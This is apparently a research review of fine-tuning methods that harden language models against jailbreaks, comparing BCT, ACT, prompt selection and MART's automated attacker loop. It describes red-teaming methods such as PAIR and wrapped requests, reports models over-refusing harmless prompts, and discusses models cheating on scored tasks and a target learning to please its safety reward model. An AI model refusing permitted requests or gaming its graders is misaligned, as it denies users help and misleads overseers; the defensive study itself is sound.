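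BCT and ACT change the model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist users' wrong suggestions, BCT moved the activations for prompts with and without the suggestion further apart, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The main results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. The harmful test set had 1,068 prompts based on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, and 2,040 from WildguardTest. The harmless test set had 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak that imitate the style of an attack. Results are given as percentages, and a good result combines low attack success with a high share of harmless prompts answered.

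| Training | ClearHarm attack success | WildguardTest attack success | Average | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 89.5 | 98.1 | 93.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 81.4 | 95.2 | 88.3 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 83.7 | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| Responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |

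BCT stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked, but it lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered by 18 percentage points. ACT stopped about a third of the attacks and lowered that share by 5.5 points. Applying both together gave almost the same result as BCT alone (6.6% of attacks succeeded, and the model answered 75.7% of harmless prompts), perhaps because ACT's loss had too small a weight to matter.

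The test sets of harmless prompts are small. On XSTest, the model answers ten fewer of the 86 prompts after BCT, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after overlap. On WildJailbreak it answers about 25 fewer, which is much more than noise would explain. Those prompts are harmless requests written in the style of an attack, so the model seems to have learned, in part, to refuse the style, as in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. BCT's loss does not discourage this, because every target is a refusal.

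A developer could probably reduce these needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and picked the model with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on two other test sets. Some of the rejected settings led to fewer needless refusals but smaller safety gains. They also left out harmless training prompts, which are usually added to prevent such refusals, so that they could compare the methods in isolation.

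Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge. On responses the researchers had picked to be difficult, they agreed with 91% of its verdicts on harm but only 79% of its verdicts on needless refusal. This lower agreement, along with the sample size, makes the figures for harmless prompts less certain than those for harmful ones.

BCT also reduced attack success more than ACT did in all four Gemma models, but the remaining rate varied. After BCT, attack success on ClearHarm was 2.1% for Gemma 2 2B and 33.7% for Gemma 3 4B. ACT reduced attack success from 71.3% to 13.5% in Gemma 2 27B without making the model answer fewer harmless prompts, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% in the similarly sized Gemma 3 27B.

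### Fresh responses against older ones

Irpan and colleagues use the term *specification staleness* for the risk that old training responses enforce outdated rules. Generating new responses with the current model removes this risk by design, provided that the model already follows the new rules on plain requests. Irpan and colleagues also describe *capability staleness*, in which the responses come from a weaker model, so training on them may make the new model worse, though this has to be tested by experiment.

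Their experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, support the claim. They compared BCT with fine-tuning on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older OpenAI model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% before training, 89.1% after training on its own responses and 66.4% after training on the older model's. It resisted wrong suggestions 89.2% of the time after training on its own responses, and 81.4% after training on the older model's. The Gemma models also scored higher on MMLU when trained on their own responses, by 0.7 to 8.8 points.

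For jailbreaks, the older responses came from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless prompts when trained on its predecessor's responses, but it also resisted fewer attacks. The Gemma 3 models resisted more attacks when trained on responses from Gemma 2. Attack success on ClearHarm was 3.9% for the 4B model and 6.1% for the 27B model, compared with 33.7% and 11.0% when they were trained on their own responses. However, they also refused more harmless prompts, and the 27B model answered 69.9% of those in WildJailbreak instead of 89.4%. In each case, changing the source of the responses traded safety against helpfulness without making the model clearly better or worse. MMLU scores were at most 1.6 points higher with the model's own responses.

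The older model's age may explain the difference, as Irpan and colleagues suspect, but the kind of response the model had to imitate may also explain it. Reasoning through an exam question takes ability that GPT-3.5-Turbo lacked, while refusing takes very little, so a weaker model's refusals may be nearly as good as a stronger one's. There is good evidence that a developer should not train on a much weaker model's answers to hard questions, but only weak evidence that a model's own refusals are always the best ones to use.

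A model's own responses can also be worse training data than another model's. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were scored, then retrained it on responses it had generated itself. This reduced the cheating. Replacing up to half of those responses with ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a similar model that had not been trained to cheat, reduced the cheating further, while responses from the more capable 70B version made the training less effective.

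### New requests, new wrappers and new attackers

Irpan and colleagues trained on HarmBench requests and tested on requests from other collections, so their results show protection for new requests. The tests pooled seen and unseen wrappers, so protection against new wrappers remains very uncertain. Attack success on the ClearHarm prompts was 2.9% overall. If every successful attack used an unseen wrapper, the success rate on unseen wrappers would be 5.8% with such wrappers in half the prompts, or 29% with them in only a tenth.

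Follow-up studies in 2026 have also mostly tested on requests not used in training. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five reasoning models on about 100 pairs each. The wrapped requests came from PAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. They tested each fine-tuned model on fixed PAIR prompts for new requests, then against a separate attacker they had trained by reinforcement learning against that model. They gave the attacker 40 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives attack success in percent.

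| Model | Fixed: untrained | Fixed: BCT | Fixed: ACT | Re-run: untrained | Re-run: BCT | Re-run: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 51.0 | 2.4 | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 88 | 57 | 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 97 | 15 | 0 |

ACT did at least as well as BCT against every re-run attack, which reverses the ranking on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shah and colleagues think this is because BCT trains a reasoning model on its whole chain of thought, while ACT acts on the few tokens just before the reasoning starts. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' reasoning with reasoning from the model before fine-tuning that led towards answering. Every ACT-trained model still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT-trained models followed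 the inserted reasoning. However, ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. MMLU does not measure needless refusals of requests that merely look harmful, which were BCT's main drawback in the Gemini experiments.

The re-run figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. After BCT, fixed prompts succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B for 51% of requests, while the trained attacker succeeded for only 36% with 40 attempts at each, so it evidently missed attacks already known to work. Its starting examples also came from PAIR, so its prompts may have resembled those used in the BCT training.

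Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use on-policy self-distillation but give the frozen copy the plain request instead of a refusal instruction. Over the tokens that the model writes in response to the wrapped request, training reduces the average of

log p(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | plain request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

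On fixed prompts for new requests, this method did about as well as BCT. Attack success was at most 1% on three models, compared with at most 4% for BCT. When the attack was re-run, attack success stayed near 1% with this method but was higher with BCT. The size of the gap is unclear, because the paper's abstract implies an average of 13% for BCT and its results section gives 5%. BCT also reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on tests of mathematics, science and instruction-following. Shah and colleagues found only a small drop in MMLU score after BCT on the same model, so the damage likely depends on the training settings.

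A third study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit. It applied the same filter to 400 WildJailbreak requests, which left 65 to 175 per model. After BCT, average attack success across five models went from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm, stayed at 23% on a second test set, and rose from 23% to 25% on held-out WildJailbreak requests. The small training set may explain this, though Shah and colleagues got large effects from about 100 pairs. The choice of test prompts may also matter, because the held-out requests are plain ones (WildJailbreak calls them "vanilla"), and BCT gives a model no reason to refuse more of those. The training did change the models in other ways, such as cutting the effect of a user's wrong suggestion on Gemma 3 27B by more than half.

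Gautam and colleagues did test seen and unseen wrappers separately, but for a different fault. They fine-tuned three models on reckless advice about extreme sports, with a standing instruction that described the fault. The models then behaved almost normally without the instruction, but gave misaligned responses 29% to 40% of the time with it. One pass of BCT, on about 200 responses that each model had given without the instruction, brought the rate close to zero. Reworded and indirect versions of the instruction, which the BCT training had not included, drew misaligned responses at most 3% of the time. In two similar experiments, on medical and financial advice, the protection held less well against an openly malicious instruction. The protection therefore spread to variants of a known wrapper, but jailbreaks vary far more than these instructions did, so the result is only modest evidence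 about an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### When the plain response is already bad

Consistency training extends a model's behavior on plain requests to adversarial versions of them, so if that behavior is unsafe, the training can make the model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues warn of this and use a filter partly to prevent it.

Africa and Mani tested this danger on models they had given various faults. In models that were already sycophantic, BCT raised sycophancy by 10 points on average, though it fell in 7 of 20 runs and the overall change could be chance. ACT raised it by 18.8 points, and it fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The models' responses to unwrapped prompts were often sycophantic too, so the training reinforced the fault. But both methods cut cheating on tasks by about 50 percentage points, so training does not always worsen a fault in the starting model. Africa and Mani suggest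 that sycophancy is a stable habit that survives changes to the prompt, while cheating takes many forms and is easier to disrupt.

This danger is easier to control for jailbreaks than for sycophancy, because a judge can check whether the model refused the plain request, while checking for sycophancy requires knowing the right answer. But the filter covers only the training pairs, and refusals can weaken on other requests. Africa and Mani scored their models on StrongReject after several kinds of consistency training. Most of this training used methods other than BCT and ACT, and tasks unrelated to refusal. Average harmfulness rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. Scores that close to zero had little room to fall, but such a consistent rise is a reason to test plain harmful requests again after training, as well as wrapped ones.

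## Choosing prompts and keeping the model helpful

A developer with thousands of adversarial prompts must choose which ones to train on. The developer must also choose harmless prompts to include, because training only on refusals makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Gupta and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing one part of the data at a time, so their results help with both choices.

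### Selecting prompts by harmful rate

Gupta and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by its *harmful rate*:

harmful rate = (number of sampled responses judged harmful) / (number of responses sampled)

A prompt's harmful rate estimates one minus its acceptance rate. In the earlier one-parameter calculation, this also equals the average push from each accepted response, so training on prompts with a high harmful rate should change the model most.

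Of the 5,000 prompts in their run, 2,607 drew no harmful responses in 64 samples, five drew only harmful ones, and the remaining 2,388 drew a mix. Training on prompts that never draw a harmful response changes the model very little, for the reason given in the gradient argument, and prompts that draw only harmful responses provide no safe ones to train on.

Both exclusions have drawbacks. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing no harmful response in 64 samples, so the 2,607 discarded prompts probably include some that would work for an attacker who tried enough times. The model also gets no training on the five prompts that always succeeded, which are the strongest attacks in the set. Adding an instruction to refuse might produce the missing safe responses. Gupta and colleagues suggest having a stronger model write them and the target model reword them, with the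 same judges checking the result.

WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3 voted on each response, and two votes were enough to label it harmful. If each classifier mistakenly passed 10% of harmful responses and their mistakes were independent, the vote would pass only 2.8%. In practice, the classifiers probably tend to misjudge the same responses, which would make the gain smaller.

Even a 2.8% error rate matters for the hardest prompts. If 90% of a prompt's responses are harmful, about a fifth of the responses the judges accept will be harmful too. A developer who chooses harder prompts is therefore also choosing the ones whose training responses are most likely to be harmful.

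Most of the usable prompts were fairly weak attacks. Only 436 of the 2,388 had a harmful rate of 40% or more, and 741 drew harmful responses in at most three of 64 samples. Gupta and colleagues sorted the prompts from hardest to easiest, trained in that order and evaluated the model halfway, after 1,194 prompts, where the harmful rate had fallen to about 9%. They chose the halfway point after looking at the distribution of harmful rates, because they judged that training on the easier half would add little.

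Training took about 120 updates, each using a batch of ten examples, and changed only a small set of added parameters. Finding the prompts took far more work because it required 320,000 responses and three verdicts on each.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a random half of the usable prompts. Each prompt kept the same safe response in both runs. About half of the random selection would also have been in the hardest half, so the comparison understates the difference between hard and easy prompts.

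### The rise in refusals

The table shows results on WildJailbreak for this model and for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. "Look-alikes" are harmless requests written in the style of an attack, for example by giving the model a role to play. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused |
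|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Plain harmless prompts (control) | 12.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Training the 8B model on the hardest half cut attack success sharply but made it refuse most look-alikes. Refusals also rose from 4.5% to 32.0% on a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts.

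Any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so Gupta and colleagues ran a control in which they trained the model on the same number of plain harmless prompts, paired with its own responses. Refusals of look-alikes rose by 10 points, compared with 61 after training on the hardest half. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose only from 4.5% to 4.7%. In the 3B model, refusals of look-alikes rose by 3 points in the control and 76 after adversarial training. Most of the over-refusal therefore came from the adversarial data, not from fine-tuning itself.

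However, training on helpful answers alone, as in the control, can weaken refusals that already worked. In the 8B model, attack success on ClearHarm, the set of unambiguously harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%.

Other studies have found the same rise in refusals. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports that five models trained only on refusals soon refused nearly everything. Three of them, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refused over 80% of harmless prompts within 10 updates, and the other two did so within 30. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone also led a model to refuse harmless ones, so the problem is not specific to supervised fine-tuning.

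*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an explanation. When a model trains on a refusal of prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly as

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the model's parameters. If K is large, an update that makes the model refuse one prompt also makes it refuse the other. The study estimated K for small samples of harmful, harmless-looking and harmful-looking but harmless prompts. It was high between the harmful prompts and the ones that only looked harmful, and it stayed high throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals raised the refusal rate on both together and did little to separate them.

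### Mixing in harmless look-alikes

If a model learns to refuse prompts because of their style, training it on harmless prompts in that style with helpful answers should correct this. The WildJailbreak dataset contains suitable prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how language models rewrote harmless requests using the same tactics as the dataset's attacks, and GPT-3.5 then answered them.

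Gupta and colleagues used these prompts but replaced the answers with the target model's own. They sampled four responses to each look-alike and kept the prompt if WildGuard classified at least one as an answer rather than a refusal. During training, they alternated harmful and harmless examples one for one, keeping the harmful examples and their order the same as before.

On the 8B model, adding look-alikes to the hardest half reduced refusals of new look-alikes from 83.8% to 49.0% but raised attack success from 2.1% to 5.1%. Adding them to the random half reduced refusals from 78.6% to 30.0% and raised attack success from 3.1% to 7.9%. The training data still contained just as many harmful prompts and refusals, so much of the earlier over-refusal must have come from the lack of helpful answers to prompts in that style.

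The filter limits the remedy because it removes the prompts for which the model most needs a helpful example. The 8B model refused 17.5% of its sampled responses to look-alikes. If every prompt had the same refusal rate, all four responses would be refusals for only about one prompt in a thousand. The filter removed about 9% of prompts, so refusals were concentrated on certain ones. A developer could draw more samples for these prompts or use the model's answer to the same request without its wrapping.

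The 3B model benefited less. Even with look-alikes added, it refused 66.2% of new look-alikes after training on the hardest half and 52.4% after training on the random half, compared with 14.3% before any training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Two models from one family are weak evidence for that, and the 3B model also started with far more successful attacks to correct.

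Results on a second source of prompts, WildGuardMix, are less encouraging than those on WildJailbreak. Before training, attacks from this set succeeded 3.2% of the time against the 8B model, and the model refused 20.2% of the set's look-alikes. Training on the random half with look-alikes made both rates worse, raising them to 4.4% and 39.8%. Training on the hardest half lowered attack success slightly, to 2.9%, but raised refusals of look-alikes to 51.2%. The 3B model did become safer on this set. Attacks against it succeeded 6.5% of the time before training, 1.8% after training on the hardest half, and 3.8% after training on the random half.

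### Hardest prompts or a random half

Once the training data includes look-alikes, the choice of harmful prompts involves a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Compared with training on a random half of the harmful prompts, training on the hardest half lowered attack success on WildJailbreak by about 3 points for both models, but it increased refusals of look-alikes by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model.

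Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on very hard prompts makes the model refuse aggressively, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions. But the run on the hardest half also presented its prompts in order of difficulty, so the order could also explain the difference between the two runs. They list only one random seed, so it is hard to say how much of a 3-point difference is chance.

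Which selection is better depends on how often users send each kind of prompt. If users sent 10,000 prompts written in the style of an attack, and 100 of them were harmful, the untrained 8B model would give about 12 harmful responses and refuse about 2,200 harmless requests. Training on the random half with look-alikes would prevent about 4 of the harmful responses but add 750 refusals. Training on the hardest half would prevent about 6 but add 2,600 refusals. Using the hardest half may be worth the extra refusals if the harm is severe, but it probably isn't for most kinds of request.

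### Which harmless prompts to add, and how many

General instruction data is easy to obtain but contains few prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether this resemblance matters. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and leave the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that had lost its safety training and fine-tuned it on refusals mixed with either 248 of these matched prompts or about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

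The model refused 95.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when trained with Alpaca, and 1.0% when trained with the matched prompts. On a difficult set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones, it refused 99.9% with Alpaca and 59.2% with the matched prompts. However, attack success on SORRY-Bench was higher with the matched prompts, at 8.0% compared with 1.4% for Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered 85.7% of the harmful requests in that benchmark. Over-refusal rose again when the researchers reworded the matched prompts to be less like the harmful ones. They detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses unusual wordings, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

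A few look-alike prompts do not help much when mixed into a much larger training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added 250 to a set of 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals, just over 1% of the total. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 53%, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 59%. Using the same look-alikes in a separate stage before the refusal training worked better. That stage moved the models' internal representations of harmful and look-alike prompts further apart. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts and Llama-3-8B answered 85%, with little change in safety, though Llama-3-8B lost a few points on some knowledge tests.

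Developers also have to choose the proportion of harmless data. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied this proportion for a small Brazilian Portuguese model while keeping the refusal data fixed. As general data grew from 10% to 50% of the mix, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt at shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares. The test had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so the differences above 40% are one or two responses, too few to identify the best proportion.

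In an earlier attempt, the same team increased the number of harmful prompts but kept the general data at 200 examples. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 11%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the share brought over-refusal down to 23.5%. A developer who adds harmful prompts between rounds should therefore add harmless ones too.

No single proportion of helpful examples seems to suit every model. Zbib and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mixes with 70%, 80% and 95% helpful examples. Even at 95%, it refused 26.1% of harmless Arabic prompts, up from 10.6% before training. At the same proportion, Fanar-1-9B, an Arabic model, refused 8.6% of harmless prompts, down from 28.8%, but it refused only 79.0% of harmful ones and needed a larger share of refusals in its training data to refuse more of them. The mixes also differed in the total amount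 of training, so the proportion may not explain all of the variation. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), 100 harmless examples were enough to greatly reduce over-refusal from a peak of 54.7%, but attack success rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

The wording of the refusals also affects how many harmless prompts the model answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. The model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on the full refusals and 71% when trained on only the explanations. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another, and average attack success on four tougher test sets was about the same (20%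 against 21%). Explanations that named the specific harm worked better than generic ones.

Kim and Kim used another model to edit the responses, so they did not test self-generated ones. But a developer with 64 samples for each prompt could apply the idea without editing, by choosing safe responses that give reasons over ones that open with a stock apology.

### Comparing two models on both measures

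Zbib and colleagues say that one model *dominates* another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On WildJailbreak, the untrained 8B model dominates the control, which let more attacks succeed and refused more look-alikes. On WildGuardMix, the untrained model also dominates the model trained on the random half with look-alikes.

Most comparisons are less clear. The mixed runs refuse 35 fewer look-alikes per hundred than the unmixed runs, but they also let three more attacks succeed per hundred attempts, so they are not strictly better trade-offs, as Gupta and colleagues describe them. A developer might still reasonably prefer the mixed runs, depending on how much each kind of error matters. Averaging the two rates into one score hides that judgement.

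Zbib and colleagues recommend setting a target for one measure before training, then choosing the version that does best on the other. They required models to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts and, among the versions that did, picked the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. Raising the target to 95% increased refusals of harmless prompts by 8 to 23 percentage points in four models, and no tested version of the fifth met it. When they repeated the selected runs with three random seeds, results varied by about a point or less, but one model still met the 90% target in two runs and missed it in the third.

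The comparison also depends on what counts as a refusal. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish full answers, direct refusals and *safe partial compliance*, in which the model answers the harmless reading of a request and withholds anything dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5% of their 1,100 look-alikes, and the figure rises to 99.7% if safe partial answers are included. A classifier with only two labels would have to count those partial answers as either refusals or compliance. These rates should not be read as typical of everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused.

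### Why a lower attack success rate does not show recognition of harm

Attack success can fall because a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more willing to refuse anything. *Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology, separates these two changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Then

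d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt better. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse. A model that refuses 50% of harmless prompts and 84% of harmful ones has a d′ of about 1, and so does a model that refuses 16% and 50%. The two differ only in willingness.

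Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 models they tested were more willing to refuse when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained instructions to refuse than when it contained instructions to answer. The instructions had much smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the prompts it should refuse from those it should answer. This suggests that a refusal instruction can be used to generate training responses without improving the model's judgement about which prompts to refuse.

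The same formulas apply roughly to Gupta and colleagues' WildJailbreak results if we count every non-harmful response to an attack as a refusal. Before training, d′ is 2.0 for the 8B model and 1.9 for the 3B model. The table gives d′ after training and the share of look-alikes each model would have refused if it had reached the same attack success rate only by becoming more willing to refuse, with d′ unchanged.

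| Model and training data | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Expected from willingness alone | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 53% | 1.0 |
| 8B, hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 8B, random half plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 29% | 1.9 |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 65% | 1.0 |
| 3B, hardest half plus look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 47% | 1.4 |
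| 3B, random half plus look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 34% | 1.4 |

None of these runs improved d′. The runs that reduced attack success the most also reduced d′ the most. The best result came from the 8B model trained on a random half with look-alikes, and it is almost exactly what greater willingness alone would have produced. Training on the hardest half would look like the clearest success on the 8B model if attack success were the only measure.

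The calculation probably exaggerates the decline. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often give safe answers that are not refusals. If the untrained models gave such answers more often than the trained ones, their true refusal rates on attacks were lower than assumed here, and their original d′ was lower too. The figures still provide no evidence that the training taught the models to recognise harm.

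Fine-tuning on a mix of safe responses and helpful answers can make some models better at refusing harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues measured refusals on both kinds of prompt and used d′ to express how well each model separated them. With 95% helpful examples, d′ rose from 1.9 to 2.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. With 80%, it rose from 1.2 to 2.2 in Fanar-1-9B. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Gupta and colleagues also used, it hardly changed (2.1 to 2.2 with 95% helpful examples). The helpful answers came from an existing dataset, so it is unclear whether the models' own answers would work as well.

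A low d′ also does not prove that a model lacks information about which requests are harmful, because d′ measures only its responses. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, a model refused less reliably, but a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the model's internal activations.

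## Repeating the training against an updated attacker

The selection methods above draw on a fixed collection of prompts. The collection is much less useful after one round of training, because most prompts that drew harmful responses no longer do, and a prompt that the model always answers safely adds nothing to the gradient. To get new prompts, a developer can train an attacker against the current target model, fine-tune the target on its safe responses to the attacker's prompts, and repeat. MART, which Ge and colleagues built at Meta, does this for four rounds.

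### One round of MART

The attacker and the target model both started as LLaMA-65B, an early Meta language model, fine-tuned on almost 4,000 general questions and answers. Ge and colleagues removed most of the harmful prompts from this data, so the target began with very little safety training. People also wrote roughly 2,400 adversarial prompts for the project, each with a topic, such as illegal activities, and a style of attack. About 1,700 were for training and the rest for testing.

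The attacker first learns to imitate these seed prompts. The researchers give it one and fine-tune it to write another with the same topic and style. Each round then has five steps:

1. The attacker receives prompts that drew harmful responses in the previous round (in the first round, the seed prompts) and writes new ones like them.
2. The target model responds to each new prompt.
3. Two reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences, score each response. One scores safety and the other helpfulness.
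4. If the safety score is low, the new prompt joins the attacker's training set, together with the older prompt that led to it. If the safety score is above 0.8 and the helpfulness score is above 0.4, the new prompt and the response join the target's training set. The researchers discard everything else.
5. Fine-tuning updates both models, and the next round starts from the updated versions.

These thresholds worked best of those the researchers tried, but the results changed little across the range. Looser thresholds let in more data but did not always produce a better model.

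When a response is judged harmful, its prompt therefore goes into the attacker's training set, not the target's. The target trains on attacks it has just resisted, although easy prompts teach it the least. Strong attacks reach the target indirectly, because the attacker learns to write more prompts like the ones that worked and the target resists some of these variants in the next round. Those variants then enter the target's training set with the safe responses. If an attack and all its variants work every time, the attacker keeps writing them and the target never gets a safe response to learn from.

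Safe responses were scarce in the first round because few of the untrained target's responses passed both thresholds. The researchers therefore had the target answer again with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, telling it to identify the danger and not to respond directly. They added these responses to the pool and applied the same filter. Some hard prompts could then be used directly to train the target, because they drew an acceptable response with the instruction even if they had drawn a harmful one without it. The researchers dropped the instruction after the first round because it no longer improved safety much and tended to make the model overcautious.

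In the last round, the target had nearly stopped changing, and one response per prompt gave too few examples. So the researchers sampled several responses to each prompt at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the sampling is) and picked one at random from those that passed.

### Results over four rounds

The table gives the violation rate, the percentage of responses that scored below 0.5 for safety. The in-house test has 752 of the project's own prompts, and the second row uses 2,312 adversarial prompts that Anthropic published. The last row covers the prompts the attacker wrote in each round.

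| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

The first round removed about half of the violations on the in-house test and 44% of those on Anthropic's prompts. The fourth removed only 18% and 5% of the remaining violations, or about eight prompts on the in-house test and nine on Anthropic's. Those reductions are small enough that chance could explain them. The first round also used the safety instruction, so its larger gain did not come only from training against the attacker.

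The attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round, even though the target had become safer on both fixed tests. At that point the attacker was improving about as fast as the target, but it fell behind afterwards.

Ge and colleagues stopped after round four because they could no longer easily collect enough training data. The attacker learns only from its successes, and by then nine in ten of its prompts failed. They suggest that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, such as prompts from human testers or other automated methods. This attacker's failures do not show that the target had become hard to attack by other means.

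### When the same judge selects and scores

MART reduced violations on the in-house test by 84.7% according to the safety reward model, but by about 54% according to human raters. The reward model had also chosen the training responses, so four rounds of training had taught the target model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The table compares the two sets of violation rates, in percent, and includes three chat models that had much more safety training.

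| Prompts and rater | Before training | After MART | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2-Chat-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test, reward model | 31.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| In-house test, people | 17.2 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic's prompts, reward model | 26.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's prompts, people | 12.1 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

A judge that makes mistakes at a steady rate cannot produce this gap. Suppose that the reward model flags a share s of truly harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, and that h is the true rate of harmful responses. Then

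measured rate = s h + f (1 − h).

If s and f stay fixed, a change in h moves the measured rate by (s − f) times that change, so the measured rate can't change by more than h does. On the in-house test, the measured rate fell by 26.6 points, but h fell by only 9.2 points if the human raters are right. In that case, the reward model's error rates must have changed as the target's responses changed. The reward model flagged many responses that people accepted before training, but flagged fewer responses than people did afterwards.

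This could mean that the target had learned to score well on the reward model in ways unrelated to harm. However, the reward model also undercounted violations by ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about half on the in-house test, and OpenAI did not train those models against it. It may rate responses as safer when they are written in the style of safety-trained models. The human ratings are the better estimate of how much MART helped, and they still show a large improvement. Because people rated only the starting and final models, the estimates of each round's gain come only from the reward model.

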